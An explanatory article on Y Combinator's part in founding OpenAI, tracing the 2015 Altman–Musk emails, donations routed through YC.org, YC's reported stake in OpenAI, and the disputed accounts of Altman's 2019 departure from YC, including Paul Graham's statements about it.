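# Y Combinator's part in founding OpenAI, and Paul Graham's remarks on the company

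## How Y Combinator helped to start OpenAI

Y Combinator (YC) is an American firm that invests small sums in very young companies and advises their founders. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. One of its two chairmen, Sam Altman, was YC's president at the time, and the first plans for the laboratory had YC's name on them. People have since argued over how much money YC contributed to OpenAI, how Altman came to leave YC, and what Paul Graham, YC's best-known founder, thinks of the business that OpenAI has become.

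### The people and the organisations

Graham, a programmer and essayist, started YC in 2005 with Jessica Livingston, Robert Morris and Trevor Blackwell. YC takes in startups in groups called batches, buys a small share of each company and works closely with the founders for three months. According to *2017 YC Annual Letter* (Altman, 2017), at the beginning of 2017 YC ran two batches a year, paid $120,000 for 7% of a company and had funded 1,470 companies, including Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe.

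Livingston and Graham married in 2008, according to Wikipedia's *Jessica Livingston*. Her role at YC was judging people. In his essay *Jessica Livingston*, Graham recalls that he, Morris and Blackwell asked applicants technical questions while she mostly watched, and that the three men then asked her for a verdict.

Altman was in YC's first batch, in 2005, with a location-based phone app called Loopt. He became a part-time partner at YC in 2011. In 2014 Graham retired, and the founders asked Altman to take over as president. Livingston and Altman discussed this history on The Social Radars, the podcast she hosts with the YC lawyer Carolynn Levy. Altman had wanted an operating job, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* he says that Graham persuaded him by arguing that running YC was closer to running a company than to investing.

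A year later, on 7 October, Altman (2015) announced YC Research in *YC Research*. It was a nonprofit laboratory for work poorly suited to startups: work with a very long horizon, very open-ended questions, or technology that no one company should own. He promised $10 million of his own money and wrote that the purpose was not to help YC's startups or its profits. VentureBeat reported at the time that the laboratory would make its intellectual property free to everyone. YC Research was to start with a single group, which Altman expected to announce "in a month or two". He did not name it, but he had been discussing an AI laboratory with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, since the spring.

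### From a "Manhattan Project" to a foundation

Most of what the public knows about those discussions comes from emails that surfaced through Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit Musk brought over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. OpenAI published some of them, and the court released more as exhibits when a jury heard the case in the spring of 2026. The emails date from the time of the events, so they are better evidence than anyone's recollection ten years later, but they are still a selection put forward by parties who wanted to win the case.

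In the earliest of the emails, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He asked whether YC should "start a Manhattan Project for AI", and thought he could get many of the top 50 or so people in the field. He suggested that some kind of nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk answered two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

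Altman may have been raising money for the idea even earlier. On the podcast, Livingston reminded him of a photograph she had taken of his calendar for 1 April 2015, which listed meetings with Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Larry Page. Altman replied, "I think that's when we were trying to get OpenAI set up." He was guessing more than nine years later, and the photograph shows only whom he was due to meet.

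On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan in five parts. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, by The Verge's reporter Hayden Field, lists it as Exhibit 5. The laboratory would aim to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a first-class requirement. Seven to ten people would start the work in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was not obvious what that meant, five governors would decide. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The last three names are blacked out in the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, which comes from the 2024 court file.

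Altman also proposed paying the researchers a competitive salary plus equity in YC, which would give them a large possible gain "uncorrelated to what they build". He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. Scientists who own part of an invention have a motive to sell it or keep it secret, even when the public would be better off if it were published or never released. YC equity would instead give the researchers a small share of several hundred unrelated startups, so they could still get rich without having that motive.

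Altman hoped that Musk would do more than govern, perhaps by visiting once a month to talk with the researchers. He suggested a role like that of YC's "part-time partners", the title YC gave to people with limited roles, such as the investor Peter Thiel. Under the June plan, YC would supply the premises, the equity and the job titles. Musk replied that evening, "Agree on all."

Brockman, previously Stripe's chief technology officer, traces the idea for OpenAI to a dinner in August 2015 with Musk, Altman, the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever and a few others. He says that Musk and Altman came with a clear vision of a safe AI project for humanity's benefit, and that he and Altman then began to gather a team.

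By October Altman and Musk were discussing money and control. According to Field's summary of Exhibit 7, Altman suggested that Musk commit $100 million and asked about a further $30 million over five years. A draft announcement a month later gave "more than $100M" as the total from all donors, so the $100 million may have been the target for everyone together. Altman also proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. Musk wanted to settle governance first because he did not want to pay for something that went in the wrong direction.

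### Musk's objection to "YC AI"

On 20 November Altman said the laboratory would be a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on its board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to that rule.

In his answer, which OpenAI (2024) reproduced in full, Musk said the laboratory should be "independent from (but supported by) YC, not what sounds like a subsidiary". He also objected that paying people in YC stock along with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He thought a standard C corporation (an ordinary American company with shareholders) would probably be better, with a nonprofit in parallel.

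Musk did not explain his complaint about incentives, so any account of it is partly a reconstruction. He probably meant that the researchers' money would come from two sources with different purposes. A charity devoted to AI for everybody's benefit would pay their salaries, while much of their possible wealth would depend on an investment firm's portfolio. Researchers with stock in every YC batch would have a reason to favor YC's startups with attention, advice or early access. The stock would also pay nothing extra for good work at the laboratory. Altman had presented that as an advantage in June, because a researcher with no stake in an invention has no reason to exploit it. Musk, who wanted to beat Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, may have seen it as a defect.

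His own remedy had the opposite weakness. Staff at an ordinary company can own stock in it, which gives them a strong reason to make it succeed but also brings back the conflict that Altman had set out to avoid. Neither man had a way to offer rewards as large as a startup's without giving the researchers a financial interest in someone's profits.

OpenAI, a defendant in the lawsuit, reads the exchange as proof that Musk questioned the nonprofit from the beginning. He did question it on 20 November. But Field also describes an email from the same month, Exhibit 12, in which Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", the section of the US tax code that covers charities, with any surplus going into the laboratory's cash reserves. Musk probably sent it a couple of days after the C-corporation remark, because it opens with praise for a call with Brockman, and Brockman mentioned a call with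 Musk on 22 November. If so, Musk no longer doubted the nonprofit but still demanded independence from YC.

In the same exchange, Altman still offered YC's help, proposing that the laboratory share a building with YC and borrow its legal team to get started. For the name, Musk liked "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind, and Altman suggested "Axon" or something related to the mathematician Alan Turing.

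### How the YC project became a separate charity

The YC version was already well advanced by 22 November, when Brockman told Musk by email that he was sending recruits an "official YCR offer letter" from YC Research, with a salary of $175,000. A second letter gave each recruit 0.25% of every YC batch they were present for, as compensation for advising YC. Brockman would refer recruits with visa questions to "Kirsty from YC", evidently YC's finance chief Kirsty Nathoo.

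He also enclosed a link to a draft of the launch post, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*. It presented the laboratory as "the first group in YC Research", which sits awkwardly with the separate nonprofit and separate board that Altman had described two days before. Perhaps nobody had reconciled the two plans yet. (Quip, the service that hosts the draft, lets people go on editing a document, so the surviving text may be slightly later than the email.)

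Musk replied within two hours. He approved of the post "assuming adjustments for neutrality vs being YC-centric", but wrote that they should announce a $1 billion funding commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook were spending. He added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." He also asked that staff receive a cash bonus by default, which they could exchange for YC stock or possibly SpaceX stock.

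The post published on 11 December, credited to Brockman, Sutskever and OpenAI, kept much of the draft's structure and nearly all of the people named in it. Most of the changes were ones Musk had asked for.

| | Draft, "Introducing YC AI" | Launch post, "Introducing OpenAI" |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | First group in YC Research | A nonprofit research company, with no YC parent mentioned |
| Altman and Musk | Advisers | Co-chairs |
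| YC body among the donors | Y Combinator | YC Research |
| Sum committed | More than $100 million | $1 billion |

OpenAI filed its articles of incorporation as a charity on 8 December, the same day Altman and Musk were exchanging drafts of the opening paragraphs. It was therefore a separate legal entity before the public had heard of it.

YC stock remained part of OpenAI's pay after Musk objected to it. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that the founding team received $275,000 a year plus 0.25% of YC stock, and could switch permanently to a $125,000 annual bonus, or the equivalent in YC or SpaceX stock. He did not know whether anybody had switched. New recruits got the bonus arrangement that Musk preferred. Brockman counted $125,000 as equal to 0.12% of YC. At that rate, a founder's 0.25% was worth about $260,000 at the time. He expected that nobody would be able to sell the stock for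 eight years.

### The announcement of 11 December 2015

In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without having to earn a financial return. That wording is based on a draft Musk wrote three days earlier. The founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

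The donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Livingston, Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research. The Future of Life Institute (2015) published a copy that day with the same list, so OpenAI has not revised the names since. Livingston gave as an individual, separately from YC Research, and a later sponsor list from OpenAI still includes her. Neither list includes the amounts donated.

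"In total, these funders have committed $1 billion", the founders wrote, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Fortune (2015) described this the same day as "the $1 billion donated", but a commitment is only a promise to give money. The emails make this promise look even less firm. Less than three weeks earlier, the figure had been a little over $100 million, and it rose because Musk cared how it would sound and offered to make up any shortfall himself.

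The post lists Blackwell as one of seven founding members besides Sutskever and Brockman, all described as "research engineers and scientists". He was also on the draft's list, and was one of the eight people Musk wrote to that afternoon to congratulate them on a great beginning. So one of YC's four founders joined the technical staff, another gave money, and the president they had chosen was co-chair. When Brockman explained the pay scheme in February, he treated Blackwell, Sutskever and himself as special cases, without saying why.

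*OpenAI* (2015), Y Combinator's own announcement, was a single sentence with a link: "The first group affiliated with YC Research is OpenAI". "Affiliated with" is looser than the draft's "in", and fits what Musk had asked for. But in his letter of February 2017, Altman called YC Research "a non-profit research division of YC" and counted OpenAI as one of its five groups, alongside projects on basic income and new cities. He wrote that YC Research sometimes ran groups itself and sometimes funded outside organisations, but did not specify which OpenAI was. OpenAI was legally separate, but readers who later took it for a YC project could point to Altman's letter.

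Altman and Musk made the public case for the laboratory in a joint interview at its launch. Altman argued, as quoted in The Verge's *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit* (2015), that if many people had AIs, those AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as decent people collectively protect everyone from a "Dr. Evil". His June email had called this the "distributed version of the future". Musk promised to be "super-conscious personally of safety" and to make any serious risk public.

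The record contains much less from Graham and Livingston. Neither wrote or received any of the 2015 emails in the compilation, and the launch posts don't quote them. By then, Graham had been retired from the presidency for more than a year. Livingston discusses the founding most fully in the podcast, recorded around December 2024, where she introduced OpenAI as a nonprofit that Altman "started as a side project to explore AI". Altman told her that the founders expected only to write papers and perhaps release some open-source technology, and that a nonprofit seemed right for that, especially given their worries about safety. The plan he sent Musk in June 2015 was more ambitious: to build the first general AI. He also remembered that everybody would take a meeting about OpenAI, but that it was "shockingly hard to actually raise money". Livingston thought donations could never have paid for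 the computing power OpenAI turned out to need, and Altman agreed that with hindsight he would have chosen a different structure.

### OpenAI's later legal forms

OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice since it launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. In March 2019 it announced a capped-profit subsidiary, which limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control. In 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. It is now called OpenAI Group PBC (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026), and the original nonprofit is called the OpenAI Foundation (Fortune, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, 2026).

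## What money passed between Y Combinator and OpenAI

About $26 million of OpenAI's early donations came through a charity with Y Combinator's name, though outsiders such as Musk seem to have given most of it. Y Combinator also owns part of OpenAI's business. One report puts its share at 0.6%, which would be worth several billion dollars.

### Pledges and payments

The nine donors on OpenAI's launch list committed a total of $1 billion. In May 2023, TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* found from tax filings that the nonprofit had received $133.2 million by the end of 2021. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database entry drawn from the tax forms, gives yearly figures that add up to the same total: $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018, $33.6 million in 2019, and less than $3 million in 2020 and 2021 combined.

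OpenAI therefore received about 13 cents for every dollar announced, and a good part of that came from donors who weren't on the list. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Dustin Moskovitz funds, gave $30 million. Another $30 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which lets donors stay anonymous. The table shows what the nine named donors are publicly known to have paid. Musk's figure comes from the 2026 trial and the rest from TechCrunch.

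| Donor named in 2015 | Known payments to the nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Altman | $3.78 million, a loan he forgave with interest |
| Musk | Roughly $38 million, including rent |
| Hoffman | About $6 million through his foundation |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing (with Microsoft, at least $800,000) |
| Infosys | Confirmed a gift but gave no amount |
| Brockman | OpenAI would not give details |
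| Livingston | OpenAI would not give details |
| Thiel | No record of a gift |
| YC Research | Nothing |

Musk had claimed to have given OpenAI $100 million, and later about $50 million. TechCrunch could trace only around $15 million to him, and calculated an upper limit of $57.4 million by subtracting everyone else's known gifts from the total. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk testified that he gave roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and rent for OpenAI's offices.

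Bloomberg compares this with "the $1 billion he initially pledged", but $1 billion was the figure for all the donors together. In his November 2015 email to Brockman, Musk promised to cover whatever the others didn't. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned him about it on the stand, and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes Musk as visibly irritated.

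OpenAI's return for 2016, on Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax forms, lists $13,784,637 in contributions. Altman's forgiven loan accounts for $3,784,637 of that, and the remaining $10 million is exactly what a charity called YC.org paid OpenAI that year. So none of the 2016 contributions can have been a direct cash gift from Livingston, Brockman or Thiel. Livingston may have given through YC.org, or in a later year. If she gave through YC.org in 2016, the amount was probably modest, because donors other than Musk and Hoffman seem to have given the charity only about $600,000.

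OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. But the tax return for that year puts the principal at $3.75 million, so perhaps he had agreed to lend more than OpenAI needed. Altman gave the same $3.75 million figure in court, where he also testified that he gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity he held. Bloomberg does not report which equity he meant. It may have been the YC stock that formed part of the founding team's pay, in which case some of that stock came from Altman's own holdings.

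### The detour through YC.org

YC.org was a grantmaking charity, formed in 2015 and legally separate from YC Research. Cause IQ's *Yc Org*, a profile based on the charity's tax filings, lists Altman as chief executive, so he was running the charity that passed on the money while co-chairing OpenAI, which received it.

In 2016 the Musk Foundation gave YC.org $10 million, and YC.org gave OpenAI $10 million. An OpenAI spokesperson explained the arrangement in 2019 by saying that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had been slow to establish OpenAI's tax-exempt status. This is plausible, because American tax rules put extra supervisory duties on a private foundation when it gives to anyone other than a recognised charity. A new organisation still waiting for the IRS can therefore ask an established charity to take the money and pass it on.

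The following year YC.org gave OpenAI another $16,028,500. The two payments total about $26 million, or 55% of the donations OpenAI received in 2016 and 2017. TechCrunch worked out where much of it came from. YC.org's audited accounts show that a single contributor, who was very likely Musk, supplied $15 million of its $16.6 million revenue in 2016. Hoffman's foundation gave $1 million more. If OpenAI eventually got all $16 million, about $10 million of the $26 million has no known donor.

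YC.org had $5.54 million left on its balance sheet at the end of 2016, according to Siviq. Even if all of that went to OpenAI, YC.org must have taken in at least $10.5 million of the 2017 payment during 2017.

The tax delay does not explain this new money well. Open Philanthropy made its first $10 million gift to OpenAI in 2017, and Hoffman's foundation also began giving directly that year, so large donors no longer needed YC.org. Some may have kept using YC.org because the arrangement already worked.

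Musk may have been one of them. If $15 million of his $38 million went to YC.org in 2016, that leaves $23 million. OpenAI received $33.2 million in 2017, of which YC.org and Open Philanthropy provided $26 million. Even if the rest of that year's money came from Musk, about $16 million of his total would still be unaccounted for. Some of that could be rent, which he paid until 2020, or later gifts through anonymous funds. But PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI’s beginnings*, an Associated Press report, dates his $38 million to between December 2015 and May 2017. If those dates are right, some of YC.org's unattributed $10.5 million was probably his as well.

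None of these filings shows that YC, the investment firm, put any of its own money into YC.org in 2017, though it could have.

### Whether YC Research gave anything

TechCrunch found that YC Research never gave OpenAI any money, but some people who have read OpenAI's tax forms name YC Research as a contributor. YC Research's own returns support TechCrunch. On Siviq, they list no grants for 2016 and one for 2017, $500,000 to the medical charity Watsi. Grantable's *Open Research Lab*, which covers later filings under YC Research's new name, lists a single grant in 2020, to a company called Trialspark.

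YC Research could not afford to support another laboratory. It took in about $1 million in 2016, spent $4.9 million and ended the year owing $5.2 million to its officers or directors. In 2017 it received a $5.5 million grant from YC.org.

The mistake probably comes from the links between the organisations. The donors' names are withheld in OpenAI's 2016 return, but it lists a payment of $164,871 from a related organisation to OpenAI's chief operating officer, Chris Clark. The same sum appears in YC Research's return, which lists Clark as president. A reader could easily take YC Research for one of OpenAI's funders because the two shared an executive, especially as the launch post had promised a donation from YC Research. YC cut its ties with YC Research in 2020, according to an update to Altman's original announcement.

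### YC's reported stake in OpenAI

None of these donations gave YC any ownership, because a charity has no shares to give its donors. YC's stake is in the for-profit business, and most of what the public knows about it comes from John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball. In May 2026 he reported that YC owned about 0.6% of OpenAI, citing one unnamed person who "knows several OpenAI investors", so the number may be second-hand.

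At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation that spring, 0.6% was worth about $5.1 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put the valuation at $1.25 trillion in November, which would make the same stake worth $7.5 billion. The $11 billion of new stock would reduce YC's stake by less than a hundredth, though OpenAI may also have issued other shares since Gruber's source gave the 0.6% figure.

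Gruber traces the connection to YC Research, which he says "seeded" OpenAI in 2016, but the tax returns rule that out. YC must have acquired its stake separately, after OpenAI had a for-profit arm to invest in. The earliest investment in that arm that TechCrunch reports is $50 million from Hoffman's foundation, which it dates to 2018. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus was already writing about YC's stake in December 2023, so YC acquired it between 2018 and then. Gruber does not name the fund that holds the stake or the price YC paid.

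### Altman's indirect interest

Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. That December, in the article Gruber quotes, Marcus called this "only half the truth" because Altman owned part of YC, which owned part of OpenAI. Marcus guessed that the indirect interest might be worth tens of millions of dollars and argued that Altman should have disclosed it.

Altman confirmed the interest under oath on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had challenged the truth of Altman's Senate testimony, The Mendocino Voice reported from the courtroom. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* says Molo suggested that Altman had misled the senators. Altman's lawyers responded in a brief, accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

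He has generally said in public that he has no *direct* stake, which is consistent with what he said in court. A person who puts money into a fund doesn't normally claim to hold equity in every company the fund owns. But the Senate statement, as reported, lacked the word "direct", and senators hearing it would reasonably have concluded that he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. Even if one accepts his narrow use of "equity", the statement left out something that mattered. How much it mattered depends on the size of his share in YC's holding, which is not public.

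The jury found for OpenAI, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not settle the point, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and the Senate testimony came up only as evidence of whether Altman could be believed.

### Graham's interest and the case for disclosing it

Gruber was more concerned with Graham's money than with Altman's. The New Yorker had quoted Graham in an article about whether Altman could be trusted, but had not mentioned that YC owned part of OpenAI. Gruber wrote that Graham "personally has billions of dollars at stake" and pointed out that Graham and Livingston are two of YC's four founders.

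Gruber's claim about billions goes further than his evidence. He had a figure for YC's stake but not for Graham's share of it, and YC's funds have outside investors. In a typical venture fund, those investors supply nearly all the money and keep about 80% of the profit, while the firm's partners divide the other 20%. On those terms, the partners would together receive about $1 billion from a $5.1 billion holding, or about $1.5 billion from a $7.5 billion holding. Even if Graham received all of that, he would have less than Gruber says.

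YC's actual terms may differ. Its founders may have invested a lot of their own money, or YC may hold the shares outside an ordinary fund. For Graham and Livingston to have $2 billion at stake between them, they would need about 39% of YC's holding at the spring valuation, or 27% at the November valuation. A share that large is possible, but nothing on the public record shows that they have one.

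Gruber's argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the interest being worth billions. Even 1% of YC's reported holding would have been worth about $50 million, which most readers would want to know about when they see Graham quoted on Altman's character. Gruber seems right to call the interest "the sort of thing that ought to be disclosed". The New Yorker's readers could be expected to know that Graham had founded YC and had once chosen Altman to run it, but far fewer would have known that YC owned shares in OpenAI. Gruber's post includes no reply from Graham or YC.

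Gruber also concedes that the money doesn't invalidate Graham's opinion of Altman. It isn't obvious how the money would affect what Graham says. A shareholder who thought the chief executive was dishonest would have good reason to want him replaced, but also a reason to keep quiet, because voicing doubts could lower the value of his shares. The conflict of interest is therefore more a reason to wonder what Graham might leave out than to doubt that he means what he says. Graham had also known Altman for more than a decade before OpenAI had any shares to sell, so he could easily have formed a high opinion of him regardless of the money.

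## Altman's departure from Y Combinator and Graham's account of it

In March 2019 Altman stepped down as YC's president, and days later OpenAI announced him as chief executive of its new for-profit subsidiary. Graham agrees that he and Livingston had pressed Altman to give up one of his two jobs. Several people familiar with the events have told reporters anonymously that Altman had put his own interests first and that YC's partners no longer trusted him. Graham denies that distrust was the reason. The two accounts overlap more than the dispute over the word "fired" suggests, but they conflict on whether Graham knew of the partners' complaints when he acted.

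### The press reports of late 2023

YC said at the time that Altman was leaving to spend more time on OpenAI, and the public had no other explanation for more than four years. The Washington Post published a different one on 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board fired Altman and the same day he announced his return. In *Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*, Dwoskin and Tiku (2023) wrote that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco in 2019 to remove Altman, his protégé.

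Three people familiar with the incident told the reporters this, according to the text that Gulf News republished. Two of them, and a fourth person, said that Altman had a reputation for putting personal priorities ahead of his duties, and that his absences annoyed colleagues and some of the startups he was supposed to help. One source named OpenAI as the largest of those priorities. The reporters also described a fund through which Altman and his brother Jack invested in startups he had found through YC, but called it a concern unrelated to his removal. Graham did not respond to their request for comment.

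Graham did speak to The Wall Street Journal, which reported a month later that longtime partners had lost confidence in Altman as he spent more time at OpenAI, and that YC's leaders had asked him to resign. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me," Graham said. He thought "fired" was the wrong word because Altman "agreed immediately".

Graham's answer did little to settle the matter. Several readers pointed out that a person who agrees at once to a demand for his resignation has still lost his job because somebody else wanted him gone. The answer also put Livingston in the role that the Post's sources had given Graham. Both accounts could be right if Graham made the journey and Livingston did most of the talking.

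### Graham's statement of May 2024

Graham gave a fuller account on X on 30 May 2024, shortly after Helen Toner raised the question again in a podcast interview. Toner was one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman from OpenAI, and she was discussing that decision. She said the four had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", Fortune (2024) reported. She also said that YC had fired Altman before OpenAI did, and that this "was hushed up at the time". Toner was relying on press reports for the YC story, so her interview adds no evidence about 2019, but it gave the claim a much larger audience.

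In his statement, Graham wrote that Altman had run both organisations for several years. When OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told him that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, YC should find somebody else to run it. Altman agreed. Graham wrote that "we didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other", and that they would have been fine if Altman had found another chief executive for OpenAI and devoted himself to YC.

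TechCrunch's *Paul Graham claims Sam Altman wasn't fired from Y Combinator* (2024) notes that two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, published an op-ed at about the same time as Graham's statement. The statement therefore helped Altman's side in a public dispute about his honesty, though there is no evidence that Graham coordinated it with OpenAI.

The statement changes the question from whether Altman agreed to go to whether he could have stayed. Some critics still called Livingston's message an ultimatum and said YC fired Altman when he would not give up OpenAI. That stretches the word "fired" too far, because many employers forbid a second full-time job, and few people would say they fire every employee who chooses the other job. The criticism would be much stronger if Graham and Livingston had already decided they wanted Altman out, because they would then have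 offered to let him stay only out of politeness.

### The New Yorker's version and the replies to it

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz made roughly that case in April 2026 in their New Yorker profile of Altman, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. They interviewed him more than a dozen times, and based their account of his time at YC on conversations with several YC founders and partners and on material from the period. John Gruber reproduced the passage, along with Graham's replies, in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man When He*.

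According to Farrow and Marantz, several partners were so frustrated with Altman's behaviour by 2018 that they complained to Graham. Graham and Livingston "apparently had a frank conversation with Altman". Graham then started telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Altman told some partners that he would resign as president and become chairman.

The reporters wrote that Graham has been "unambiguous" in private that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him. They reported that Graham once told YC colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." In his statement to the magazine, Graham said that YC's founders had no legal power to fire anyone: "All we could do was apply moral pressure."

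Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had not resisted leaving. He has also maintained, in public and in recent depositions, that YC never fired him.

Graham replied on X within days, denying that he and Livingston had "removed" Altman because partners distrusted him. He said he kept insisting on this because "it's so annoying to read false accounts of my own actions", not to defend Altman.

Graham traced the remark about lying to a conversation after Altman resigned. A YC partner told him that some of the partners, himself included, had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. Graham replied that Altman had told YC's founders that every partner was happy, so he must have been "either out of touch or lying to us". In another post, Graham wrote that every YC president tends to tell the founders this. He said Altman's successor had done the same and was also mistaken, so the founders had learned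 to ask the partners themselves.

Graham's version is milder than the magazine's because he left open the possibility that Altman didn't know, and because he was talking about only one subject. A listener could easily have remembered only the harsher half of the sentence. But Graham could also have softened the remark in his memory after seven years, or made another, blunter remark that he has forgotten. In the posts Gruber quotes, Graham explains what he remembers saying and does not flatly deny the words in the magazine.

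### Whether Altman had to leave

The accounts largely agree on what happened between Altman and the founders. In all but Altman's, the founders took the initiative. In Graham's, Livingston told Altman that he could not run YC while working full-time on OpenAI, and Altman accepted that. In The New Yorker's, he agreed to leave after a frank conversation. So Altman probably could not have kept both jobs even if he had wanted to, and it can be true both that he chose OpenAI and that the founders made him give up YC.

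Graham's point about legal power rules out a formal dismissal, but people often resign under pressure from someone who could not have dismissed them. The phrase "moral pressure" also fits awkwardly with his remark to the Journal that Altman agreed immediately, since someone who agrees immediately needs very little pressure. Perhaps Graham was describing the founders' powers in general rather than what they had to do in this case.

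Whether Altman could have stayed at YC by giving up OpenAI remains in dispute. Graham says he could have, and that Livingston made him the offer. The unnamed sources describe a decision that Altman should go, which is hard to reconcile with such an offer. Livingston could say the most about it if Graham's account is right, but the magazine's passage on YC does not quote her.

### What the dates show

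Graham says that OpenAI's announcement led Livingston to speak to Altman, so his explanation depends on the order of events. The table combines the messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* with 2019 announcements by YC and OpenAI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2018 | Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, tells him that Altman is planning an investment in OpenAI with capped returns |
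| 23 April 2018 | Zilis reports that Altman wants to start a first round within four to six weeks, through an unusual subsidiary |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman tells Musk that the company exists, has raised its first round and has him as chief executive |
| 8 March 2019 | YC announces that Altman is moving from president to chairman |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary |
| 20 May 2019 | Altman announces that Geoff Ralston is taking over as YC's president |

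If by "announced" Graham means the public announcement, he has the order wrong. YC announced Altman's change of role on a Friday, and OpenAI (2019) introduced the subsidiary the following Monday. VentureBeat reported that day that the news came days after Altman had stepped down at YC. Livingston must have spoken to Altman before either announcement.

The mistake does not discredit Graham's account. The subsidiary already existed by 6 March, and Altman had been planning something like it for about a year, so YC's founders had plenty of time to learn of it privately. Graham may have been referring to when they heard of it, or he may have conflated the events when he wrote about them five years later.

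The date of the conversation matters more for whether Altman had a real choice. In early March 2019 he was already chief executive of a company that had raised money, and he was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment in it, so finding somebody else to run OpenAI would have been difficult. If Livingston spoke to him in 2018, while he was still working out the structure, he could have chosen YC much more easily. But The New Yorker also dates the partners' complaints to 2018. An early conversation therefore makes Graham's offer more believable, but also more likely to have had something to do with the complaints.

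### The chairman who became an adviser

YC first described Altman's new role on 8 March, writing that "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC", as quoted in People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator's President Sam Altman to step down*. He would have more time for OpenAI and would still share responsibility for YC's long-term success, which doesn't fit well with a simple choice between two jobs. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, also reported for Reuters that he would remain as chairman.

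This gives some support to the claim that Altman was slow to let go, since he was keeping a senior title at YC after choosing OpenAI. There is also an innocent explanation. Companies often make a departing chief executive chairman to reassure people, and YC published the news under its own name. The arrangement did not last. When Altman (2019) named Ralston as his successor ten weeks later, he wrote that he would "remain an advisor to YC" and did not mention being chairman. He also wrote that he was excited to focus on OpenAI more fully, and that he cared about YC more than he had thought he would care about any organisation.

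Farrow and Marantz found that YC later edited its post to say that Altman had "stepped away from any formal position at YC", and then deleted that sentence too. A surviving copy of the March post by Y Combinator (2019) covers the larger batch, the new venue for investors and a possible move to San Francisco, but does not mention Altman. The reporters place the chairman line in a May 2019 post announcing a new president. They may have confused the two posts, because press coverage shows that the line was already in the March post, and it is missing from the surviving copy of Altman's May post. That would be a small error, since YC withdrew the wording either way.

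They also found a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that still listed Altman as YC's chairman in 2021. Altman says he did not know about it until much later. A filing can easily carry over an old title, so this is poor evidence that he still had the job.

### Whether distrust was the reason

Nearly every account of Altman's departure gives OpenAI as part of the reason. The Post's sources complained that he was absent and had other priorities, and one of them named OpenAI as the main one. The Journal reported that the partners had lost confidence in him because of the time he spent there. Graham says that YC needed someone who was not working full-time elsewhere. These accounts may all describe the same problem. Partners who had to work around Altman may have seen his divided attention as selfishness, while Graham thought he had taken on too many jobs.

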